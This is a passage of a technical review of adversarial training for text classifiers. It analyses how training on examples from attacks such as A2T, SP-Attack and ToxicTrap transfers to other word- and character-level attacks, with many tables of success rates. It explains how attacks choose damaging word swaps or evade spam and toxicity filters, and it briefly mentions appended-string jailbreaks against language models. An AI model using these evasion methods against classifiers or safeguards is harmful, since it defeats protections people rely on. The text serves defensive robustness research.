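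| | A2T-MLM | 29.9% / 13.1% | 75.4% / 77.5% | 34.4% / 20.3% | 89.7% / 84.8% |

The attack success rate fell in 59 of the 64 comparisons, which Yoo and Qi take as evidence that the protection extends to other attacks. But in 12 of those 59, it fell by less than two points. Training on A2T's examples lowered A2T's success rate by an average of 21 points and the success rate of the four other attacks by an average of 7.

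The average drop in success rate for the other attacks also varied widely between datasets, from 17 points on IMDB to 6 on Yelp and 3 on both MR and SNLI. The contrast between attacks was clearest for BERT on SNLI, where A2T's success rate fell from 53.3% to 15.6% while PWWS still succeeded on 97.5% of the texts. On MR, TextFooler's success rate went from 91.6% to 90.6%.

Training a classifier on examples from one multi-word attack can make it more vulnerable to another. On Yelp, training BERT on A2T-MLM examples raised TextFooler's success rate against it from 55.9% to 67.7%.

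### Replayed examples show much larger gains

The same classifiers look far more robust on saved adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi tested the A2T-trained BERT on texts that had all fooled the ordinary BERT. Across six attacks, the A2T-trained BERT classified 76–95% of them correctly on IMDB, 72–92% on Yelp, 32–66% on MR and 40–56% on SNLI.

The table sets TextFooler's replayed examples beside its fresh attacks.

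| Dataset | Replayed examples classified correctly after A2T training | Fresh success rate, ordinary BERT | Fresh success rate, A2T-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, the retrained classifier correctly classifies 87% of the old adversarial examples, but TextFooler finds new ones slightly more often than before. Much of the improvement on old examples probably has little to do with adversarial training. When Si and colleagues changed only the random seed, BERT classified about 76% of the old IMDB adversarial examples correctly.

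### Mixing clean and adversarial texts

Because an attack supplies only a limited number of examples, Si and colleagues fill in the space between them with mixup. This method blends two training texts inside the network, producing lists of numbers that correspond to no readable sentence. For representations x_i and x_j with labels y_i and y_j,

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. As in TextMix, the label is split in the same proportion as the texts.

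The blending happens after a randomly chosen layer of the transformer (7, 9 or 12). The TMix version blends the vectors at every position, while the SMix version blends only those at the opening marker. Either text in a pair may be original or adversarial. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the unblended texts plus a loss that measures how far the predictions for blended texts are from their split labels.

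Si and colleagues generated the adversarial examples once, using a trained classifier, and tested the retrained classifiers with new attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack, and all mixup results in it use SMix.

| Classifier, dataset and attack | No defence | Adversarial examples | Mixup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 14.8% | 27.2% | 22.5% | 31.5% |
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.0% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
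| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 24.2% | 25.8% | 32.0% | 60.9% |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 17.4% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, PWWS | 28.4% | 25.3% | 31.5% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, TextFooler | 5.4% | 9.7% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | 28.1% | 24.8% | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 6.4% | 12.5% | 22.3% | 49.2% |

The combination did best in all eight rows and lowered clean accuracy by at most about one point. On AG News, adversarial examples alone provided most of the gain for RoBERTa, raising accuracy under PWWS from 47.5% to 67.0%. Adding SMix raised it to 70.0%.

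PWWS also had to make more edits. It changed 37.48% of the words to fool the undefended RoBERTa on IMDB, or about 81 words in an average review, and 59.68%, or about 128 words, to fool RoBERTa trained with adversarial examples and TMix. Many readers might not recognise the review after so many replacements, so some of these successes are probably invalid. A higher edit count also doesn't always mean fewer successes, since SMix required fewer edits than TMix here (45.30% of words) but left accuracy under attack higher, at 55.1% compared with 50.4%.

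The training examples came from the same attack used in the test, so these results don't show whether mixup helps against a different attack.

### Edit counts during training

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tracked the edit count across epochs. At each step, their white-box attack picks the word whose removal most reduces the probability of the correct class and finds the nearest point at which the classifier's decision would change. It then chooses the synonym that moves the text's vector furthest in the direction of that point.

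In one film review, replacing "great" with "smashing" lowered the probability of the correct label from 96.4% to 50.1%. Replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" then lowered it to 15.9%, so the attack needed both changes.

Meng and Wattenhofer attacked the training texts again in each epoch and added the successful adversarial examples to the training set. The attack's success rate on test texts fell gradually. The share of words it replaced rose at first, then began to fall after some epochs. They suggest that the classifier first learns to handle adversarial examples with many replaced words, which leaves those with few.

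The average number of words changed in successful attacks can fall even if no text has become easier to attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 texts, changing two words in half of them and six in the other half, for an average of four. If training forces the attack to change one more word in every text, the average rises to five. If more training then blocks the attack on all but five of the texts that need seven changes, the average drops to (30 × 3 + 5 × 7)/35, or about 3.6.

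The cap on replacements could add to the effect. The attack stops after 50 replacements on IMDB and 25 on AG News, so a text that comes to need more is excluded from the average.

If the explanation is right, adversarial training may leave some texts whose classification a few changes can still flip. But the experiment used convolutional and recurrent networks, and fine-tuned transformers may behave differently. Clean accuracy gradually fell on IMDB but not on AG News.

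### Training on several attacks at once

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can train on several. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) tested this on toxicity classifiers in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. Their attack, ToxicTrap, makes them label a toxic post as harmless by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, substituting look-alike characters, or replacing a word with one of its 20 nearest synonyms.

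One version of the defence trained a BERT tweet classifier on adversarial examples generated by ToxicTrap. Another trained it on examples from five other attacks (TextFooler, A2T, PWWS, DeepWordBug and TextBugger) and kept ToxicTrap for the test. F1 and recall in the table are averages over the three classes (hateful, offensive and neither).

| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 on unaltered tweets | Recall on unaltered tweets |
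|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 72.2% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| Five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 | 0.641 |

Training on the five other attacks protected against ToxicTrap better than training on ToxicTrap itself. Although ToxicTrap was left out of that training, it had much in common with the attacks that were included. TextBugger makes all four of ToxicTrap's character edits, and A2T draws on the same 20 nearest synonyms. The test therefore shows that the classifier could handle a new combination of familiar edits. The five attacks also supplied more adversarial examples, which could explain why they worked better.

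Performance on ordinary tweets fell, perhaps because some of the training labels were wrong. In one tweet, for example, PWWS replaced the offensive word with "curious", but altered tweets like this keep their toxic label in training.

Bespalov and colleagues attacked only toxic posts, so every adversarial example in training had a toxic label. A classifier could do well on their test by treating odd spellings and strange synonyms as signs of toxicity. Measuring how often it flags harmless posts with the same edits would show whether it does this.

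The benefit was smaller on longer texts. For two classifiers of Wikipedia comments, training on ToxicTrap's examples lowered the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 60.3% against one and from 98.8% to 71.7% against the other. Bespalov and colleagues report results for training on examples from several attacks only for the tweets.

### Between characters, words and sentences

Two recent studies separate the training and test attacks more clearly. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on messages altered in one of two ways, by adding a letter to a word or by inserting invisible characters. They then tested it on seven other kinds of alteration and compared it with a filter trained on every kind. The table shows the share of altered spam messages that each filter caught.

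| Change to the message | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter (one of the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Missing letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Symbols such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
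| Different word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Codes that reverse the display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Letters from another alphabet | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that protection transfers almost completely between similar edits but much less well to letters from another alphabet, where a gap of 19.8 points remains. The evidence for transfer between similar edits is weak, because the undefended filter already caught 94–97% of the messages with those edits and training could add only a few points.

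The largest gain from transfer was on letters from another alphabet, where accuracy rose by 38 points, about two-thirds of the gain from training on them directly. A Cyrillic "а" and an extra letter may both break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, so the filter could generalise from one to the other.

Replacing a word in an SMS did little harm to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about word-level attacks. It also used saved examples made from 300 spam messages instead of generating new attacks against each filter.

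*destroR* tests whether adversarial training on rewritten sentences also protects against word replacement, using five transformers and four collections of Bangla posts and articles. Its sentence-level attacks either paraphrase a text or translate it into English and back. The table gives average attack success rates after three kinds of adversarial training.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attack families |
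|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all families did best in every row, but by less than five points. Training on paraphrases was the least effective option even against paraphrases. Changing the pre-trained model made a much bigger difference. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against one model and 64.2% against another.

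*destroR* reports no comparable results for undefended classifiers, so its table doesn't show how much the training helped. In a separate test on one undefended BanglaBERT, paraphrasing succeeded on about 13% of texts and back-translation on 14–18%. Against the adversarially trained BanglaBERT classifiers, these attacks averaged 16.3% and 23.4%. The datasets differ, so the higher rates don't show that training did harm, but they give no sign of a benefit. All the results come from a single random seed.

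A comparison with a baseline comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*. They trained BERT on paraphrases or on texts with up to 35% of their words randomly replaced by WordNet synonyms. They then used a word-replacement attack which, judging by the matching figures elsewhere in the paper, was PWWS. These are accuracies under attack:

| Training texts | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
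| Unaltered | 59.4% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| Paraphrases | 60.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Random synonym replacements | 72.1% | 85.0% | 77.6% |

Synonym replacements helped more on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on two. PWWS also takes its synonyms from WordNet, so the training matched the attack in both type of edit and vocabulary. The exact gains are uncertain because the success rates Zhang and colleagues report don't always agree with these accuracies.

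### Which similarities matter

Two attacks can resemble each other in their edits, their source of new words, their search method or their limits. The A2T experiments give some idea of which of these similarities matter, because different pairs of attacks have different features in common.

BAE and A2T-MLM both use a masked language model to propose words. In seven of the eight cases, training on A2T-MLM's examples protected against BAE better than training on A2T's examples did, often by 10 points or more. Training therefore seems to protect better when its examples and the attack get their words from the same kind of source.

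A2T and TextFooler both use synonym embeddings, but A2T training beat A2T-MLM training against TextFooler in only four of the eight cases. This is probably because TextFooler follows much looser rules than A2T and has no limit on the number of words it changes. Against the ordinary BERT on MR, A2T succeeded on 20.9% of the reviews and TextFooler on 91.6%. Most of TextFooler's successes there were on reviews that A2T could not flip, so A2T's examples covered only a small part of what TextFooler can do.

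PSO doesn't fit the pattern, because A2T training cut its success rate on IMDB by more than 60% for both models even though PSO shares neither A2T's vocabulary nor its search method. A low starting rate doesn't explain this, since BAE's success rate against BERT on Yelp started lower and hardly fell. Training evidently gives some protection against attacks that use different words and search methods.

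On this evidence, a defender should train on examples made with the widest range of words and the loosest limits that still preserve the label. Training against a tightly limited attack may block that attack but leave the classifier almost as vulnerable as before to one that can change more words. None of these experiments tested this directly by varying only the cap on changed words between training and testing while holding the vocabulary and search constant.

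## Does training on one-word changes protect against multi-word attacks?

Training on one-word changes gives some protection against multi-word attacks, but much less than against one-word attacks. The main evidence comes from SP-Defense, a training method that Xu and colleagues designed to counter their own one-word attack, SP-Attack. On BERT, it lowered SP-Attack's success rate by an average of 30 percentage points, but those of the multi-word attacks TextFooler, BAE and CLARE by an average of only five. Apparently, changing several words could still fool the classifier on many of the texts where changing one word had worked before the training.

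### How SP-Defense alters the training texts

SP-Defense takes a fine-tuned classifier and trains it further on texts that mostly have one changed word and keep their original label. It changes a word in one of three ways:

- *Gradient-based replacement* picks the position and the new word that seem likely to do the most damage.
- *Random replacement* puts a random word from BERT's vocabulary at a random position.
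- *Special word replacement* puts a word typical of another class at a random position.

SP-Defense makes a gradient-based replacement in half of the texts in each batch. For each of the others, it randomly uses the original text, a random replacement or a special word. If the three options are equally likely, only a sixth of each batch is unaltered.

The gradient-based method estimates the log probability of the correct class after word w replaces the word x_i. It uses the same linear approximation as EUBA, the algorithm that finds the most damaging words for SP-Attack, but starts from the original word instead of a mask:

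v = log f(y | x) + g_i · (e_w − e_{x_i})

Here g_i is the gradient at the original word, and the e's are the embeddings of the new and old words. SP-Defense makes the replacement with the lowest v.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful" a 0.94 probability of being positive. Each word embedding has two numbers, "wonderful" is at (1, 0.5), and the gradient of the log-probability there is (0.8, −0.2). The dot product of this gradient and the change in embedding estimates how much a replacement word changes the log-probability. For "terrific" at (0.9, 0.4), the product is −0.06, so the estimated probability is 0.89. For "plastic" at (−0.5, 0.5), it is −1.2, so the estimate is 0.28. SP-Defense would therefore choose "plastic" over "terrific" and train on "The plot is thin but the acting is truly plastic", labelled positive.

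This estimate needs one forward and one backward pass per text. EUBA masks every word in turn, so it would need 43 of each for an average AG News item. The estimate is less accurate than EUBA's method, and SP-Defense doesn't check whether the chosen word flips the label.

Special words are meant to cover attacks that introduce words outside BERT's vocabulary, which the other two methods can't supply. A word t qualifies for texts of class y if

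max over other classes y′ of [log freq(t, y′)] − log freq(t, y) > 1

where freq counts how often the word occurs in training texts of a class. With natural logarithms, the word must be at least 2.7 times as frequent in some other class. If "dull" occurs 60 times in negative reviews and 15 times in positive ones, the difference is log 4 ≈ 1.39, so SP-Defense may insert it into a positive review.

None of the three methods checks that the label is still correct after the text is changed. A reader might well consider a review with "truly plastic" acting negative, yet SP-Defense trains the classifier to label it positive. This could teach the classifier to discount any single word that contradicts the rest of the text, which would help against SP-Attack but could also make it less sensitive to words such as "never".

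Training with SP-Defense is fast because the method doesn't search for a successful attack. Training BERT with it took 1.1 to 1.4 hours, depending on the dataset, compared with 3.5 to 15 hours with A2T and 0.5 to 1.1 hours with random replacements alone.

### Results against SP-Attack

The table gives SP-Attack's success rate before and after SP-Defense.

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
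|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% → 33.7% | 89.9% → 43.1% | 78.7% → 14.9% |
| MR | 93.5% → 61.8% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 85.9% → 26.9% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% → 68.8% | 85.1% → 73.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% → 64.4% | 94.2% → 68.4% | 86.1% → 32.3% |

Xu and colleagues report average falls of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT. The gains were large in most cases but absent for DistilBERT on MR and RoBERTa on SST-2. Clean accuracy changed little, dropping by at most 1.4 points.

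Chandler reports that the system cut an attack's success rate from 66% to 33.7%. These figures match SP-Attack's success rates against BERT on AG News after training on random replacements (66.2%) and after SP-Defense (33.7%). They therefore compare two defences against a one-word attack. The improvement against multi-word attacks was much smaller.

Much of the protection didn't carry over to new sentences. For BERT on MR, the estimated one-word robustness score ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences, so hardly any one-word change could still flip the prediction. On test sentences it rose only from 77.2% to 83.1%.

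The fall in SP-Attack's success rate may also exaggerate the gain in one-word robustness. After SP-Defense, CLARE had more one-word successes against RoBERTa than SP-Attack did on three of the four datasets. On MR, CLARE flipped 40.8% of the reviews with a single change, while SP-Attack flipped 26.9%. SP-Attack chooses its 50 words by how many training sentences they can flip. When almost no training sentence can be flipped, that ranking may not reflect which words work on test sentences.

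### Results against multi-word attacks

The full results are in the appendix of the 2024 preprint. As before, an attack counts as successful only if the altered text has a sentence similarity above 0.8. Each entry shows the success rate before and after SP-Defense.

| Dataset | Attack | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% → 60.9% | 73.1% → 64.1% | 60.0% → 51.5% |
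| | BAE | 19.3% → 18.2% | 21.6% → 16.9% | 17.1% → 15.7% |
| | CLARE | 84.4% → 81.4% | 88.1% → 83.4% | 83.9% → 80.4% |
| MR | TextFooler | 72.4% → 60.1% | 70.4% → 71.0% | 65.0% → 65.8% |
| | BAE | 41.3% → 40.6% | 44.8% → 45.8% | 42.2% → 41.9% |
| | CLARE | 90.0% → 80.4% | 89.8% → 86.8% | 89.1% → 82.8% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 63.6% → 62.8% | 68.9% → 68.9% | 58.2% → 56.6% |
| | BAE | 42.8% → 42.6% | 45.4% → 45.8% | 39.2% → 40.4% |
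| | CLARE | 87.5% → 84.7% | 88.2% → 84.8% | 88.2% → 83.0% |
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 57.2% → 55.8% | 59.8% → 53.9% | 55.9% → 50.8% |
| | BAE | 37.9% → 24.9% | 37.5% → 21.2% | 37.9% → 26.2% |
| | CLARE | 83.6% → 75.6% | 85.9% → 78.1% | 84.9% → 78.8% |
| **Average** | | **62.1% → 57.3%** | **64.5% → 60.1%** | **60.1% → 56.2%** |

Xu and colleagues point out that the success rate fell in 20 of the 24 cases for BERT and DistilBERT. It also fell in 10 of the 12 for RoBERTa. They don't give an average for these attacks, but the individual changes average to a fall of 4.8 points for BERT, 4.4 for DistilBERT and 4.0 for RoBERTa.

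The hate-speech dataset accounts for much of this. Without it, the average falls are 3.9, 2.5 and 2.8 points. BAE's success rate fell by 12 to 16 points on hate speech but never by more than five elsewhere, and it rose slightly in three cases.

Many of the individual differences could be due to chance. Each attack targeted 1,000 sampled test sentences, minus those the classifier got wrong without any attack. A success rate of 60% on 900 sentences has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and retraining with another random seed would add variation. However, CLARE's success rate fell in all 12 cases, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

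### From one changed word to several

Subtracting the one-word success rate from the total success rate gives the share of correctly classified texts on which the attack succeeded by changing two or more words. The next table splits BERT's results this way.

| Dataset | Attack | One word, before → after | Several words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 11.1% → 8.1% | 54.1% → 52.8% |
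| | BAE | 6.9% → 5.1% | 12.4% → 13.1% |
| | CLARE | 32.6% → 19.0% | 51.8% → 62.4% |
| MR | TextFooler | 35.6% → 22.9% | 36.8% → 37.2% |
| | BAE | 27.5% → 24.9% | 13.8% → 15.7% |
| | CLARE | 59.6% → 41.7% | 30.4% → 38.7% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 28.8% → 22.6% | 34.8% → 40.2% |
| | BAE | 29.4% → 25.9% | 13.4% → 16.7% |
| | CLARE | 57.6% → 43.4% | 29.9% → 41.3% |
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 33.9% → 14.4% | 23.3% → 41.4% |
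| | BAE | 31.1% → 13.1% | 6.8% → 11.8% |
| | CLARE | 49.0% → 25.2% | 34.6% → 50.4% |
| **Average** | | **33.6% → 22.2%** | **28.5% → 35.1%** |

Successful attacks that changed one word fell by an average of 11.4 points, while those that changed several words rose by 6.6, offsetting more than half of the drop. The same happened with the other two classifiers. One-word successes fell by 11.2 points on DistilBERT and 9.4 on RoBERTa, while multi-word successes rose by 6.8 and 5.4.

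Training on one-word changes lowered CLARE's one-word success rate on AG News by 13.6 points but raised its success rate with several words from 51.8% to 62.4%, so its total success rate fell by only 3.0 points. On hate speech, the training lowered TextFooler's one-word success rate by 19.5 points but its total success rate by only 1.4.

The rise doesn't mean that the classifier became more vulnerable to multi-word changes. Before SP-Defense, an attack stopped once it flipped a text with one word, so the results don't show whether changing several words could also have flipped that text. The total success rate is the better measure of vulnerability, and it fell slightly.

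The split also depends on how the attacks search. TextFooler can miss adversarial examples that change only one word. Retraining can therefore make it change more words just by altering how it ranks them, even in texts where changing one word would still flip the prediction.

CLARE's results on two-class tasks are less affected, because its search doesn't miss single edits that work on those tasks. Its one-word success rate fell by 14 to 24 points on the three two-class datasets, so SP-Defense probably made many texts resistant to each individual edit that CLARE tried. Its multi-word success rate on those datasets rose by 8 to 16 points.

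Xu and colleagues don't report how many words these attacks changed, and they collected human ratings only for attacks on an undefended classifier. Some of the new successes are probably invalid because they change more words, so SP-Defense may have helped somewhat more than the averages indicate.

### Comparison with A2T and random replacement

Xu and colleagues compared SP-Defense with A2T and with training on random one-word replacements. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, for TextFooler, BAE and CLARE across the four datasets. Each pair lists the fall in the total success rate, then in the one-word success rate.

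| Training | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| A2T | 2.5 / 5.6 | 2.5 / 5.0 | 3.3 / 5.2 |
| SP-Defense | 4.8 / 11.4 | 4.4 / 11.2 | 4.0 / 9.4 |

SP-Defense did best on average, but its lead over A2T was small on RoBERTa and depended on the attack. A2T did better against TextFooler in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, perhaps because A2T and TextFooler both use synonym embeddings. SP-Defense did better against CLARE in 9 of the 12. It trains on replacements from BERT's whole vocabulary, which may prepare a classifier for the wider range of words that CLARE introduces.

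The three methods also involved different amounts of training. All the classifiers first trained for 20,000 batches of 32 texts. SP-Defense and random replacement then added another 20,000 batches, while A2T added three epochs and the undefended classifiers received no further training. Those extra 20,000 batches contain 640,000 texts, or about five passes through the AG News training set. For MR, they amount to about 75 passes if the training set had 8,500 reviews, as in Yoo and Qi's experiments, compared with three for A2T. Some of SP-Defense's advantage could come from this longer training, which might also help explain its near-perfect ρ on the MR training sentences.

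The comparison on AG News is the most informative because SP-Defense and A2T made similar numbers of extra passes through the training set (about five for SP-Defense and three for A2T), and A2T can change up to four words in an average news item. The figures are again average falls across the three multi-word attacks.

| AG News | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total success rate, A2T | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
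| Total success rate, SP-Defense | 2.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| One-word success rate, A2T | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| One-word success rate, SP-Defense | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

SP-Defense reduced one-word successes more on all three classifiers, yet A2T reduced total successes more. That is the expected result if training on multi-word changes protects better against multi-word attacks. But the differences are small, and A2T also uses a different vocabulary and a different check on sentence similarity. A cleaner experiment would train on one, two and four replacements chosen by the same method, for the same number of batches.

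### Why two words can still be enough

A simple invented model shows how training can block one-word changes but leave a text vulnerable to two-word changes. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and its margin on a text is the correct class's score minus the other's. A margin of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the correct class, and the label flips when the margin falls below zero. Assume that an attacker can change three words and that the effects of these changes on the margin add up.

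| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the original text | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect of changing word A | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Effect of changing word B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Effect of changing word C | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Margin after changing A | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Margin after changing A and B | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Margin after changing A, B and C | −2.3 | −1.3 |

Before training, changing word A flips the label. After training, no single change flips it, but changing both A and B does. An attack that may change two words therefore still succeeds, so the text moves from the one-word column to the several-word column and the total success rate doesn't change.

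More generally, let m be the margin and d₁, d₂ and so on be the effects in descending order. An attacker who may change k words can flip the label if

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k > m

To withstand two-word attacks, the classifier needs d₁ + d₂ < m, which is stricter than the d₁ < m that is enough for one-word attacks.

Training on one-word changes can still help against two-word changes because the loss can keep falling after the classifier gets the label right. At a margin of 0.4, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, so the loss on the changed text is 0.51, compared with 0.13 on the original. Further training may lower d₁ again or raise the original text's margin. If that margin rose to 2.6 and the effects of the word changes stayed the same, changing A and B would no longer change the label, but changing all three words still would.

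### When the effects do not add up

A transformer computes each word's vector from the whole text, so the effect of changing one word can depend on which other words have changed. The additive model, which sums the effects of single-word changes, can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of a multi-word attack.

One-word changes understate the effect of a multi-word attack when two words support the same conclusion and either is enough on its own. Consider the invented review "A wonderful cast and a terrific script", with a margin of 2.0. Changing either adjective might lower the margin by only 0.3, because the other still signals praise, while changing both might lower it by 2.4 and flip the label. Training on one-word changes would do little to prevent this. With only one adjective changed, the margin is still 1.7 and the loss is 0.17, barely above the 0.13 for the original,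 so training on that example would change the classifier very little.

If two changes damage the same clue, however, the second may add almost nothing. For example, changing A might lower the margin by 1.6 and changing B by 0.9, while changing both lowers it by only 1.7. Protection against either change alone would then also protect against the pair.

HotFlip, an attack that chooses changes by their gradients, takes such interactions into account by recalculating the gradients after each change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃ on the classifier's loss J as

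∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first change and x₂ the text after the first two. SP-Defense makes only one change to each text, so its training examples never contain the altered contexts x₁ and x₂ in which later changes take place.

### Evidence from spelling changes

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level classifier on AG News with a simplified version of HotFlip and tested it against a stronger version. The training version calculated the gradients once and changed 20% of a text's characters at once. The test version searched step by step, kept the ten best partial solutions and could change at most 10% of the characters. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and increased the number of changes it needed to succeed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during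 training, lowered the success rate only to 93.6%.

This experiment suggests that training against a weak search can give some protection against a stronger one. It doesn't show that training on a few changes protects against many, because the training texts contained more changes than the test attack allowed. In a separate word-level experiment, the researchers trained and tested a convolutional network on texts with one word replaced by an unknown-word marker. The attack's success rate fell from 22.1% to 9.2%, but they didn't test attacks that replaced several words.

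Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) ran a closer test in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They trained BERT on movie reviews with one-character edits, then attacked it with edits to one or two words. The one-character attack tries every allowed edit. The two-character attack keeps the most damaging edit and then tries every allowed edit to the remaining words.

The experiment compared two forms of training. Random augmentation adds reviews with a random one-character edit. Adversarial training adds edited reviews that fool the current classifier, and repeats this until accuracy under attack stops improving. The table gives accuracy under one edit, then under two.

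| Allowed edits | Ordinary BERT | Random augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 64.1% / 47.4% | 68.3% / 50.6% | 69.2% / 52.9% |
| Delete a letter | 59.2% / 39.9% | 62.7% / 39.9% | 63.6% / 40.5% |
| Use a neighbouring key | 54.3% / 34.9% | 57.7% / 32.4% | 60.1% / 36.6% |
| Insert a letter | 46.2% / 26.4% | 43.6% / 17.0% | 50.0% / 22.0% |
| Any of these | 45.8% / 24.6% | 41.0% / 15.8% | 47.0% / 20.2% |

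Adversarial training raised accuracy against one edit in every case, by 1.2 to 5.8 points. Its effect against two edits ranged from a 5.5-point gain to a 4.4-point loss. When the attacker could use any kind of edit, training on one-character changes slightly improved accuracy against one edit but reduced it against two.

Pruthi and colleagues found that training error was low but the classifiers didn't generalise to edits of new words in the test reviews. This resembles the gap between training and test sentences under SP-Defense. During training, BERT may have learned to recognise particular misspellings without learning to rely less on any one word.

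They got much better results by putting a separate spelling corrector in front of BERT. With their most robust version, accuracy was 75.0% under one edit of any kind and 68.0% under two. A corrector can repair both words before they reach the classifier, so the second edit does less damage. But this protection depends on which edits are allowed. Charmer, an attack presented in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), defeated a corrector of this kind every time once it could also change features such as the first and last letters of words.

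*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tests whether training on one-character changes protects against word replacement. The researchers trained BERT on SST-2 sentences that Charmer had altered by one character, then ran TextFooler against it. Charmer's one-character success rate fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but TextFooler's stayed at 95.2%. Training on word changes from another attack, TextGrad, lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.4%, while Charmer's rose slightly from 64.0% to 67.3%. Because the training and test edits differ in both number and type, these results don't isolate the effect of changing more words.

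The ordinary BERT in that experiment had a clean accuracy of 92.4% on SST-2, compared with 80.6% in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Their SST-2 results may therefore not be typical of a well-trained BERT classifier.

Combining several kinds of training may give broader protection. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests models that score texts, including search models, and counts a failure whenever one change raises a text's score. Individual training methods often helped against only a narrow range of changes, while a combination helped more consistently. Even with the combination, failure rates remained high when a masked language model proposed the words, although some of those changes may have been legitimate.

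Attack length seems to matter less in a different setting, jailbreak attacks on language models. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training models against 20-token strings appended to harmful requests also reduced the success of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%.

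## How does augmentation compare with perturbing embeddings or masking words at random?

Adversarial data augmentation protects a classifier of short news items about as well as random masking does, but most of the alternatives do better on long film reviews. The strongest defence in the main comparison perturbs the embeddings of all the words at once during training. Random masking was less effective in most of those tests, but it can guarantee that changing up to a certain number of words will not alter the label. The guarantee covers only a few words, and the classifier has to process many copies of every text.

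### Eleven defences under equal limits

Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked each version under the same limits. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for seven of the defences.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
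| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| Augmentation with mixup | 94.3% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

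PGD, FreeLB and FreeLB++ perturb embeddings, SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK masks words at random.

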